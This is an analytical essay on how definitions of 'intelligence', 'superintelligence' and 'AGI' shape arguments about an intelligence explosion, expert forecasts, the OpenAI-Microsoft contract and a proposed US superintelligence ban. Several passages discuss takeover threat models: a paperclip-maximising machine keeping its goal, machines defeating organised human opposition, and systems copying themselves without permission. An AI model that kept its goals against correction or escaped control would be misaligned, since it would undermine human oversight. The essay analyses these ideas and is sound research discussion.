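They doubt that using one meaning throughout can repair the argument. People sometimes reflect on their goals and change them, so we might expect a machine with greater general intelligence to do the same. If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, it is unclear why the machine would get out of control. A chess program, for example, can play far better than any person without knowing anything about the world beyond the board.

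Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replied that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its goals, but thinks it would judge any new goal by the one it already has. If a machine whose goal is to produce paperclips considers protecting ecosystems instead, it will judge both goals by how many paperclips they would lead to, and will usually keep its own. He allows for unusual exceptions, such as a more powerful machine threatening to destroy every paperclip unless the first machine switches to protecting ecosystems, and promising to maintain a mountain of paperclips if it does. The first machine would then switch because doing so would lead to more paperclips. Häggström leaves open some questions about whether there are moral truths that don't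 depend on anyone's goals.

This reply answers the charge of equivocation only if Häggström is right about how a machine would reflect. Müller and Cannon can still point out that people don't seem to judge every new aim by how well it serves their old ones. On the other side, a commenter on Fodor's post cited sociopaths who perform well at most human tasks without sharing most people's attitudes to others. The disagreement is now about whether a machine with all our abilities would keep its original goal. Defining intelligence won't settle that, and the answer may depend on how people build the machine.

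### Intelligence and power

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) objects to inferring power from intelligence. He describes telling someone that intelligence is the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel adds that by this definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

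If intelligence instead means skill with abstract ideas, the most powerful people don't have the most of it. Patel says, "The physicists are not running the world." He thinks power comes mainly from the authority and trust to get many people to work together. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people accept the government that gives him his authority. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, although Britain became powerful partly because it had many people like him. AI companies are training models to be very good at tasks such as coding, and Patel doubts that such skill is a strong sign of power.

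One answer is to divide success by the resources used, as MIRI's working definition does. *Playing Taboo with “Intelligence”*, a chapter of an online book about the intelligence explosion, gives the example of someone who receives ten billion dollars from Bill Gates. They can now achieve many more of their goals, but they haven't become more intelligent. A president's authority is also a resource, so counting it would move heads of state down the ranking. But Stalin gained his authority by outmanoeuvring his rivals, which took ability. To rank him, we would have to decide how much of his authority was a resource and how much was an achievement.

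A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum argued instead that an AI might not need anyone's trust. Human leaders need other people because no single person has all the necessary skills. An AI could run as thousands of nearly identical copies that cooperate, and it might have both a great physicist's understanding and a politician's social skill.

We also can't conclude that an ability is useless for gaining power just because the people with the most of it aren't in charge. The tallest person in the world isn't the best basketball player, but height still helps a great deal. These are good reasons to think that very capable machines could become powerful. They also make the conclusion depend on facts about copies, cooperation and access to resources, which Patel's original definition left out.

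### An explosion without a scale of intelligence

The argument for an intelligence explosion is a good test of how much depends on the meaning of "intelligence", because it requires more than machines being better than people. A machine could be better than people at everything and still be unable to build a machine better than itself. For an explosion, it must be able to use at least one ability to improve that same ability. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes AI researchers as divided over whether an intelligence explosion is possible.

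Alexander's simple example of feedback in Astral Codex Ten is a box of steroids that only a strong person can open. He also gives real examples. People became clever enough to invent writing, which let them learn from each other and do still more. Much later they discovered that iodine supplements prevent some mental impairment, and gained a few IQ points. Alexander says these cases show only that the idea is coherent. Someone who opens the box gets stronger only once. To continue, they would need a series of boxes, each with a tighter lid and better steroids than the last, and each dose would have to make them strong enough to open the next box.

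The philosopher David Chalmers tried to state exactly what such a series requires. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, begins with a version that depends on a scale of intelligence. In this version, a superintelligence is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Since some people deny that there is any such scale, he also gives a version that doesn't mention intelligence. It uses two capacities, G and H. G might be programming ability, and H is something we care about, such as the ability to do science. The premises are:

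- Whenever G increases, the ability to create systems with G increases by at least the same proportion.
- We can create systems with more G than we have.
- Any level of H comes with a high enough level of G.

Chalmers concludes that, unless something prevents it, G will explode and H will explode with it. To see why, suppose that people have a programming ability of 100 and the best machine they can build has 110, which makes it 1.1 times as good at programming as they are. By the first premise, the best machine it can build is at least 1.1 times as good as the best that people can build, so its ability is at least 121. The next machine has at least 133, and the forty-ninth is more than a hundred times as good as people.

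If the first premise fails, there may be no explosion even though every machine is better than the one before. Suppose the first machine improves on us by 10 percent, the second improves on the first by 5 percent, the third improves on the second by 2.5 percent, and so on. Programming ability never reaches 122 percent of the human level, however many machines follow.

Chalmers thinks diminishing returns may be the most serious obstacle to self-amplification, but he expects a 10 percent increase in ability to lead to breakthroughs that bring even larger increases. As an example, he says the difference between Alan Turing and an average person was fairly small, but Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance.

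The premise about H also needs evidence. Chalmers calls it an open question how closely capacities go together, and he thinks an explosion in the ability to do science is more plausible than one in the capacity to be happy. In Epoch AI's "deep" world, one underlying ability governs the rest, so H should rise along with G. But if each ability takes separate work, as in its "contingent" world, machines could become far better at programming and hardly better at anything else.

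The "unless" clause covers disasters, resource shortages, and decisions by people or machines not to build the next system. Chalmers thinks that if an explosion does not happen, the most likely reason is a lack of motivation or deliberate prevention.

### Doubts about the scale and the growth

The AI researcher Murray Shanahan also wanted to rely less on "a notional scale of intelligence". In *Satori Before Singularity* (Shanahan, 2012), he says an AI is significantly more sophisticated than people only if making a human-level AI faster, larger or more numerous wouldn't be enough to produce it. He imagines a mind that lacks our habit of dividing the world into a self and everything outside it, and so isn't troubled by some of our philosophical problems. Such a mind might surpass us at philosophy without being any better at designing machines, in which case its advantage wouldn't help it build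 more intelligent successors.

MIRI's reply to Davis, by contrast, describes hypothetical AI scientists whose only advantage is that they think a million times faster than people. They could do about 115 years of thinking in an hour but would not meet Shanahan's condition. People who say superintelligence would change the world overnight may therefore be talking about a different machine from people who say we could hardly understand it. Using MIRI's case as evidence for Shanahan's kind of mind would be equivocation, even though both involve AI that surpasses people.

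The philosopher David Thorstad took a different approach. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, accepts the idea of general intelligence for the sake of argument and questions whether it would keep growing quickly. He thinks such an unusual claim needs very strong evidence, and he gives several reasons to expect growth to slow:

- Good ideas become harder to find, as fish do in a pond where people have already caught the easy ones. For each billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, US regulators approved over forty drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s.
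- Any part of the process that can't speed up limits the rest. If nine-tenths of the work became instantaneous and the other tenth took as long as before, the whole would be only ten times faster.
- Machines need energy and materials, and they must obey the laws of physics. The transistors in the best chips are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.
- Exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear improvements on measures such as chess ratings.

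Thorstad also accuses Chalmers of equivocating in the Turing example. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent, but they didn't design computers. So the example is about skill at design, and if we judge that skill by its results, Turing was far ahead of an average person. Thorstad adds that even a good example from the early days of computing could not show that gains would stay proportionate for many generations.

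This is a strong objection to the Turing example, but the version of Chalmers's argument that doesn't rely on intelligence survives it, since G can simply be skill at design. He lacks evidence that G keeps amplifying itself. Thorstad's fishing analogy is a reason for doubt, but it doesn't show how soon ideas about AI will become hard to find, or whether better researchers could find them fast enough to compensate.

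Whether a chess program's progress looks linear or exponential depends on the scale. In the Elo rating system, every 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten. So if a program gains 400 points every ten years, its rating rises linearly while its odds of winning grow exponentially. Chalmers recognises the same problem in his own argument, saying that if it works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on a rescaled one, such as a logarithm of the first.

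Thorstad's argument is stronger when he asks what people mean by large multiples of intelligence. The number of transistors in the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence grew in proportion, computers would have become about 33 million times as intelligent. Anyone who believes this has to explain what sort of intelligence they mean and why it would bring a matching increase in the ability to design AI. According to an Effective Altruism Forum *Summary* of his paper, Thorstad also rejects Bostrom's suggestion that machine intelligence has been doubling every 18 months.

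### Replacing the word

*Playing Taboo with "Intelligence"* recommends that people who disagree about whether machines are intelligent stop using the word and say what they mean, such as "problem-solving ability". The method is named after the party game Taboo, in which a player might have to get a partner to say "baseball" without using "sport", "bat" or "hit". The chapter describes an exchange between Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who had argued that no machine could be intelligent. Yudkowsky asked whether this applied even to a program that rewrote itself, built its own nanotechnology and flew off to Alpha Centauri. Lanier could have kept refusing to call such a program intelligent, but they would still have had to discuss whether a program could do those things.

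Here is a common argument about superintelligence with and without the word.

| With the word | Without it |
|---|---|
| Machines are becoming more intelligent. | Each year's best models solve harder problems in mathematics, science and programming than the previous year's. |
| They will become more intelligent than people. | Machines will become better at AI research than the best human researchers. |
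| More intelligent machines will design machines that are more intelligent still. | Each generation will improve on the last by at least the same proportion, dozens of times in a row. |
| So machines will be far more intelligent than people. | The same machines will also become far better at strategy, persuasion and running organisations. |
| So people will lose control of them. | Machines with these abilities could get their way against organised human opposition. |

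The claim about harder problems still holds, because test results support it directly. The evidence on AI research is mixed. In Sherburn's study, a model beat people at designing experiments, but in Baig and colleagues' study, models did worse than people at choosing between proposals. "AI research" may therefore also need replacing with a more specific term.

The other three claims need evidence of their own. Chalmers and Thorstad disagree about whether improvements stay proportionate. To show that strategy and persuasion will improve too, we need evidence that machines that are better at AI research also tend to be better at these skills. The general factor in benchmark scores is weak evidence for this because few benchmarks test strategy or persuasion. Whether machines could overcome human opposition depends partly on what they have access to and who is trying to stop them. Even MIRI's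 very fast scientists might have to wait for people to build a particle accelerator.

MIRI started from Chalmers's version and produced a similar list of questions, none of which requires a single scale of intelligence. The questions are whether improvements will set off further improvements or repeatedly stall, whether other abilities will keep up, and whether the process will take decades, months or hours.

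If we state the argument without the word "intelligence", we can also see that it gives no reason to think machines would want to take control, which is why the dispute about goals matters. People could also lose control without an intelligence explosion. Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else as companies ordinarily do, which doesn't require each generation of machines to improve by the same proportion as the last.

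### Whether a definition would have helped

Bostrom defined superintelligence early in his book, but Fodor still accused him of later changing its meaning. To check whether the meaning changes, readers have to replace the word with its definition in each premise. They can do this without a precise definition, because "solves harder physics problems" and "gets its way against organised opposition" are clearly different even though both are vague.

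A definition can also move a gap to another part of the argument. If we define intelligence as power, then more intelligent machines are more powerful by definition. But test scores are then no longer good evidence that machines are becoming more intelligent, because a model may do well in an examination without having power over anyone. We still need the same evidence about how ability leads to power.

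Even people who replace the word "intelligence" can slip back into its old meanings. After substituting "efficient cross-domain optimization", *Playing Taboo with "Intelligence"* goes back to "intelligence" because it is shorter, with a request that readers remember the longer phrase whenever they see the word. Few readers will manage that for a whole book, so it is safer to use the longer phrase wherever a conclusion depends on that meaning.

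Restating the premises in rough terms is enough to reveal an equivocation. To judge Chalmers's premise about proportionate increases, people also need an operational definition of G, though not of intelligence. If G is programming ability, they might measure it by how many standard programs a machine can write in an hour, or by its rating in programming contests. Two people using different measures could disagree about whether the same series of machines showed an explosion or steady progress.

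## Claims that need fixed wording: dates, contracts and laws

Changing what people measure can also change a forecast by decades. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes an October 2023 survey that asked AI researchers two questions about when machines would outperform people at everything. One defined "high-level machine intelligence" as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both came with instructions to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and to consider only whether automation would be feasible.

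Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. They got a 50 percent chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2047, and the same chance for every occupation by 2116.

This is odd, because an occupation consists of tasks. Once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every occupation. Yet the date for occupations was 69 years later, and the gap was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

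Grace and colleagues don't know the reason. Before the question about all occupations, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then thought of a job that would be among the last to go. This may have reminded them of difficult cases that don't come to mind when someone reads "every task". *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, suggests that respondents may have imagined people keeping a few jobs, such as priest, or may not have thought carefully. If they were thinking of priests, they overlooked the instruction about jobs where being human is an advantage.

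Forecasts for the same event differed depending on how the question was asked. Half the respondents estimated how likely the event was by certain years, and the other half estimated how many years it would take to reach certain probabilities. For machines doing every task, the forecast for reaching a 50 percent chance was 34 years in the first group and 17 years in the second.

A careful definition doesn't make a forecast reliable. But without definite wording in the questions, we couldn't tell that these answers conflict. If both questions had asked about "human-level AI", the gap could have been explained by respondents having different machines in mind. Fixed wording also allows comparisons over time. The 2022 survey gave 2060 for machines doing every task, so researchers' estimate had moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, in little more than a year.

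Other surveys use other standards. A 2019 survey reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) asked when machines would collectively do more than 90 percent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AGI. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) counts a system as AGI if it is commercially available, costs no more than five times as much as the human labour, and can outperform 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation on at least 90 percent of their useful non-physical tasks. The median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with excellent forecasting records.

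That is the same year as in the survey by Grace and colleagues, but for a different event. A machine that did all office work superbly, but cost three times as much as the staff and couldn't fold laundry, would meet the Institute's definition and fail the survey's.

The Institute's dates are also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert thought 80 percent likely. Someone with exactly the median views would therefore put the chance of AGI by 2050 at only 40 percent, half of 80. The chance would pass 50 percent between 2050 and 2065. The headline "experts expect AGI by 2050" omits this condition.

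The question asked when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, so members also had to forecast each other's opinions. A member might expect AGI in 2040 but think the others would take five years to admit it. The blogger titotal criticised an earlier question to the same panel on similar grounds in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, and recommended separating beliefs about AI progress from beliefs about the panel's accuracy. The Institute corrected its description of that question but said its main findings still held.

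### Forecasts that do without the word

The panel also made forecasts that don't mention intelligence. The nonprofit METR measures the length of software tasks that AI models can complete, based on how long the tasks take human experts. The panel forecast the length of tasks that the best model would complete 80 percent of the time by the end of 2026. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3 hours among the public. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That result already exceeded the public's median and was close to the experts', with more than seven months left.

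*Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) discusses a forecast for an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This definition depends on what the company would prefer, not on how the AI works or whether it is intelligent. It is harder to check than METR's measure because no company has to make that choice, so someone would have to judge what the company would do. But it is closer to what many people want to know, which is when AI will matter more to a software company than its staff.

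### Whether AGI has already arrived

Threshold claims cause more trouble. In their 2026 *Nature* article, Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued that current language models are AGI and that showing this doesn't require an exact threshold. Daily Nous quotes them as saying that any exact threshold is "inevitably arbitrary", but that we can recognise clear cases. For example, a human being has general intelligence and a pocket calculator doesn't.

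The four researchers rely on three levels of evidence, which Johnson describes in an article for the University of California. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second includes performing at gold-medal level in olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people achieve. The researchers think models have passed the first two levels, and that it would be unfair to demand the third from a machine when we don't demand it from each other.

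This is a good answer to people who expect AGI to be perfect. But clear cases help most in judging things that resemble them, and a language model resembles a person in some ways and a calculator in others. Daniel Story, one of the philosophers who commented on Daily Nous, pointed out that the article begins by describing AGI as able to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. When critics object that models have no bodies, the article calls this a bias towards humans. Story found that puzzling, since the article's own description of AGI is based on what humans can do.

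Another philosopher, Tim Maudlin, objected to judging by behaviour alone. In principle, a large enough table of prepared answers could pass any typed test without being intelligent. Maudlin compared judging by behaviour to buying fruit, where a quick look is normally enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree, but not if we know that many people have worked hard to make convincing fakes.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argue that the *Nature* article changes the meaning of AGI. Citing Legg and Hutter, they say the term originally referred to robust, flexible competence in many environments, including new ones. They also stress that the same output can come from different processes. In an experiment on the reliability of news sources, people often withheld judgement when the evidence was thin, while language models usually gave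 a confident verdict.

The news experiment is evidence of a real weakness. But Legg and Hutter's formula counts only the rewards that an agent earns, however it earns them. Critics who require the right process as well are also departing from that definition. (Their examples from mathematics, which were isolated solutions to fairly obscure problems, have dated quickly.)

Each side can therefore accuse the other of moving the standard. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reports the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's argument that people change what counts as "real intelligence" whenever a machine achieves it, and dismiss what the machine can do as merely mechanical. The article adds that people in 1995 would probably have called today's systems humanlike. That may be true, but they might have changed their minds for good reasons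 after using one for a week and finding its weaknesses.

The standard has moved in the other direction too. *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Musser, 2026) says that AI companies have been trying to remove the boundary between machine and human that researchers once kept moving. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks that AGI arrived with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but general. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, thinks a truly intelligent system would need to read far less than a person, whereas today's models need much of the internet. Both men know how the models work. They disagree because Agüera y Arcas is judging breadth and Bach is judging efficiency.

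Another version came in September 2026, when OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a briefing on GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". Franzen (2026), in *Welcome to the AGI era*, connects his words to the definition in OpenAI's Charter, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Chen's group had said that intelligence doesn't require autonomy, so a system that answers every question brilliantly but acts only when asked could be AGI by their account and not by OpenAI's. OpenAI did not officially announce that it had reached AGI, and Horne (2026) notes in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, and one founder thinks AGI is here* that Brockman was giving a personal opinion.

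The essay *Turing cycles* (2026) responds to the *Nature* article by arguing that human-level intelligence is a "grab bag of abilities", so the answer may be yes in one sense and no in another. That is often enough for a conversation, where people can say which sense they mean, but it would not be enough for a court or an accountant.

### One claim and six kinds of definition

In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, J. E. Aguilera Briones examines how much a claim that AGI has arrived depends on the definition of AGI. The paper takes a typical claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checks it against five families of definition and one position that rejects any threshold.

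| What the definition counts | Example | Is the claim true? |
|---|---|---|
| Results on a set of tasks | Popular claims that AI does better than most people | Yes, if the set is broad enough |
| Economically valuable work | OpenAI's Charter | Undecided without evidence that AI replaces workers |
| Position in a system of levels | Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" | No, only "Emerging AGI" |
| A full profile of human abilities | Hendrycks and colleagues | No |
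| Efficiency at learning new skills | Chollet | No |
| Nothing, since any threshold reflects someone's values | Critics of measuring intelligence | No verdict |

Only the first family supports the claim. Aguilera Briones traces much of the disagreement to the phrase "well-educated adult". People who make the claim compare the machine with this adult on selected tasks, while Hendrycks and colleagues compare the two on every ability in their list, including memory. A model may therefore do better than the adult on the selected tasks but worse on the full list.

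A claim about results on tasks unsurprisingly passes a definition based on results on tasks. Aguilera Briones also wrote the claim, chose the definitions, sorted them into families and did all the scoring, and acknowledges that nobody has checked whether other people would reach the same verdicts. The evidence is from 2024 and 2025, when the best competition entry scored 24 percent on the second version of Chollet's puzzle test, so some verdicts might differ for the models of late 2026.

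Despite these weaknesses, the exercise reasonably demonstrates that people can agree about a model's scores and still reach opposite verdicts. Aguilera Briones doubts that more test results will end the dispute, and compares "intelligence" to what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called essentially contested concepts. These are words, mostly from politics, art and morality, that both describe something and praise it. People who argue about whether a painting is art may be arguing about what deserves admiration, which they can't settle by looking more closely at the painting.

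### A contract that stopped depending on AGI

The term "AGI" proved inconvenient in Microsoft's contract with OpenAI. When Microsoft invested a billion dollars in 2019, OpenAI said the money would help it build AGI. Some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology were to last only until AGI existed, and according to the public accounts that Aguilera Briones collected, OpenAI would make the initial decision about whether it did. This gave OpenAI a possible reason to decide that AGI had arrived and Microsoft a reason to deny it.

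In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft changed the procedure for declaring AGI. OpenAI would still make the declaration, but a panel of independent experts would have to verify it. Microsoft also secured rights to models through 2032, including models developed after AGI. Scientific American asked how the experts would decide.

A panel can settle a dispute without a definition, as judges do when a boxing match lasts all its rounds. Boxers accept this because judges score by familiar rules and have seen thousands of fights. The experts would have had no earlier cases of AGI for comparison. If they had come from both sides of the argument over the *Nature* article, they might have voted according to the definitions they already held, in which case the choice of panel members would have largely decided the result.

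Simon Willison (2026) quotes a joint statement of February 27, 2026, in which OpenAI and Microsoft said that the definition of AGI and the process for confirming it were unchanged. Two months later they announced new terms. In *Next phase of Microsoft partnership* (2026), OpenAI says that Microsoft's licence runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will share revenue with Microsoft through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took those words to mean that the AGI clause had ended.

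The companies have not said publicly why they made the change, so we can't be sure that the vagueness of "AGI" was the reason. But the new terms are much easier to apply. Lawyers can check whether it is 2032 and whether the payments have reached the limit without having to judge what a machine can do. When reporters asked Brockman in September whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract. He could use the word loosely because no payment depended on it, and *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes him as calling it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

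### A law against superintelligence

Unlike a contract, which binds people who have agreed to its wording, a law also applies to people who object to it. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence in the United States and pause advanced AI development until a new regulator had set safety rules. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the press release from Sanders's office, describes the aim as stopping companies from "building machines humans cannot control". Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that the full text was not yet public. People could still decide whether they liked the idea, just as they can support a speed limit before anyone proposes a number.

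Enforcing the ban would take more than that. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first is AI with capabilities that "match or exceed" those of humans "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or AI that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The second is AI that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

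The first definition is far broader than Bostrom's. He required a machine to greatly exceed people in virtually all domains of interest, while the bill's summary requires it only to match them in many. Chen's group would presumably say that language models met this standard before the bill existed. The magazine Reason made this criticism in an article headed "Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI". Its reading is fair, because GPT-6 Astra matches or exceeds most experts in mathematics, physics and programming, and a prosecutor could call that a broad range. A defence lawyer could answer that "broad" must mean nearly everything, because otherwise the bill would permanently ban the systems that it seems designed to pause. Both arguments are plausible, so an AI company would not know before training a model whether doing so would break the law.

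Some laws work with vague words. Courts have never had a precise definition of careless driving, but they have decided so many cases that drivers know roughly what it covers. This approach requires many cases, each with limited consequences. It is poorly suited to superintelligence, because the first clear case might be the disaster the law is supposed to prevent.

The second definition is closer to the sponsors' aim, and it doesn't require comparing machine intelligence with human intelligence. It would allow a machine that translated and proved theorems better than any human, as long as the machine couldn't disempower humanity. Inspectors couldn't safely test for that ability by letting a system try, so they would have to look for earlier signs. This may explain why the bill also covers systems with listed "precursor" traits, as Reason reports. Such a trait is useful to inspectors if the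 law defines it as a specific ability, such as a system's ability to copy itself to other computers without permission, and includes a test for it.

### A test for the purpose

The new contract terms and METR's measure resemble a speed limit. Drivers and police can agree on whether a car was doing 40 in a 30-mile-an-hour zone, and the limit prevents enough accidents to be worth having. It doesn't define dangerous driving, since someone can drive dangerously at 20 in fog or safely at 40 on an empty road. People who need to settle a bet, a payment or a prosecution likewise need a test they can all apply. The test doesn't have to define intelligence, and a machine could pass it without being intelligent by anyone's definition.

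The right test depends on what it is used for. Aguilera Briones distinguishes settling disputes from other purposes such as forecasting and triggering precautions. A safety rule can reasonably apply too early, since inspecting a harmless system wastes only some time and money, but a clause that ends a partner's rights should not, because each false alarm would wrongly end those rights. So even if Microsoft, OpenAI and Congress agreed on what superintelligence is, they would have good reasons to use different tests for it.

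Critics reply that this moves the argument to the choice of test, where it is less visible, and that whoever chooses the test decides the result. Aguilera Briones points out that a declaration of AGI can raise companies' value and trigger or delay regulations. A company that writes, applies and can later revise the definition therefore has a great deal of power, while countries that adopt other people's definitions have very little. The nineteen Latin American countries in one index receive about 1.12 percent of global AI investment, although they produce about 6.6 percent of global economic output. Microsoft could renegotiate its contract with OpenAI, but a government that had copied the same definition into its laws would have had no part in the negotiations. Chen's group similarly criticizes industry leaders who judge AGI by profitability.

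The critics are right that choosing a test is partly a choice of values, and that people with money at stake shouldn't make it alone. Their interest in the result doesn't make the test wrong, but it is a good reason to have someone else apply it, as the 2025 contract did. Someone who chooses the tasks after seeing a model's scores can also produce almost any verdict they like. If they have to choose beforehand, they can still make the test harder or easier, but they can't be sure who will pass.
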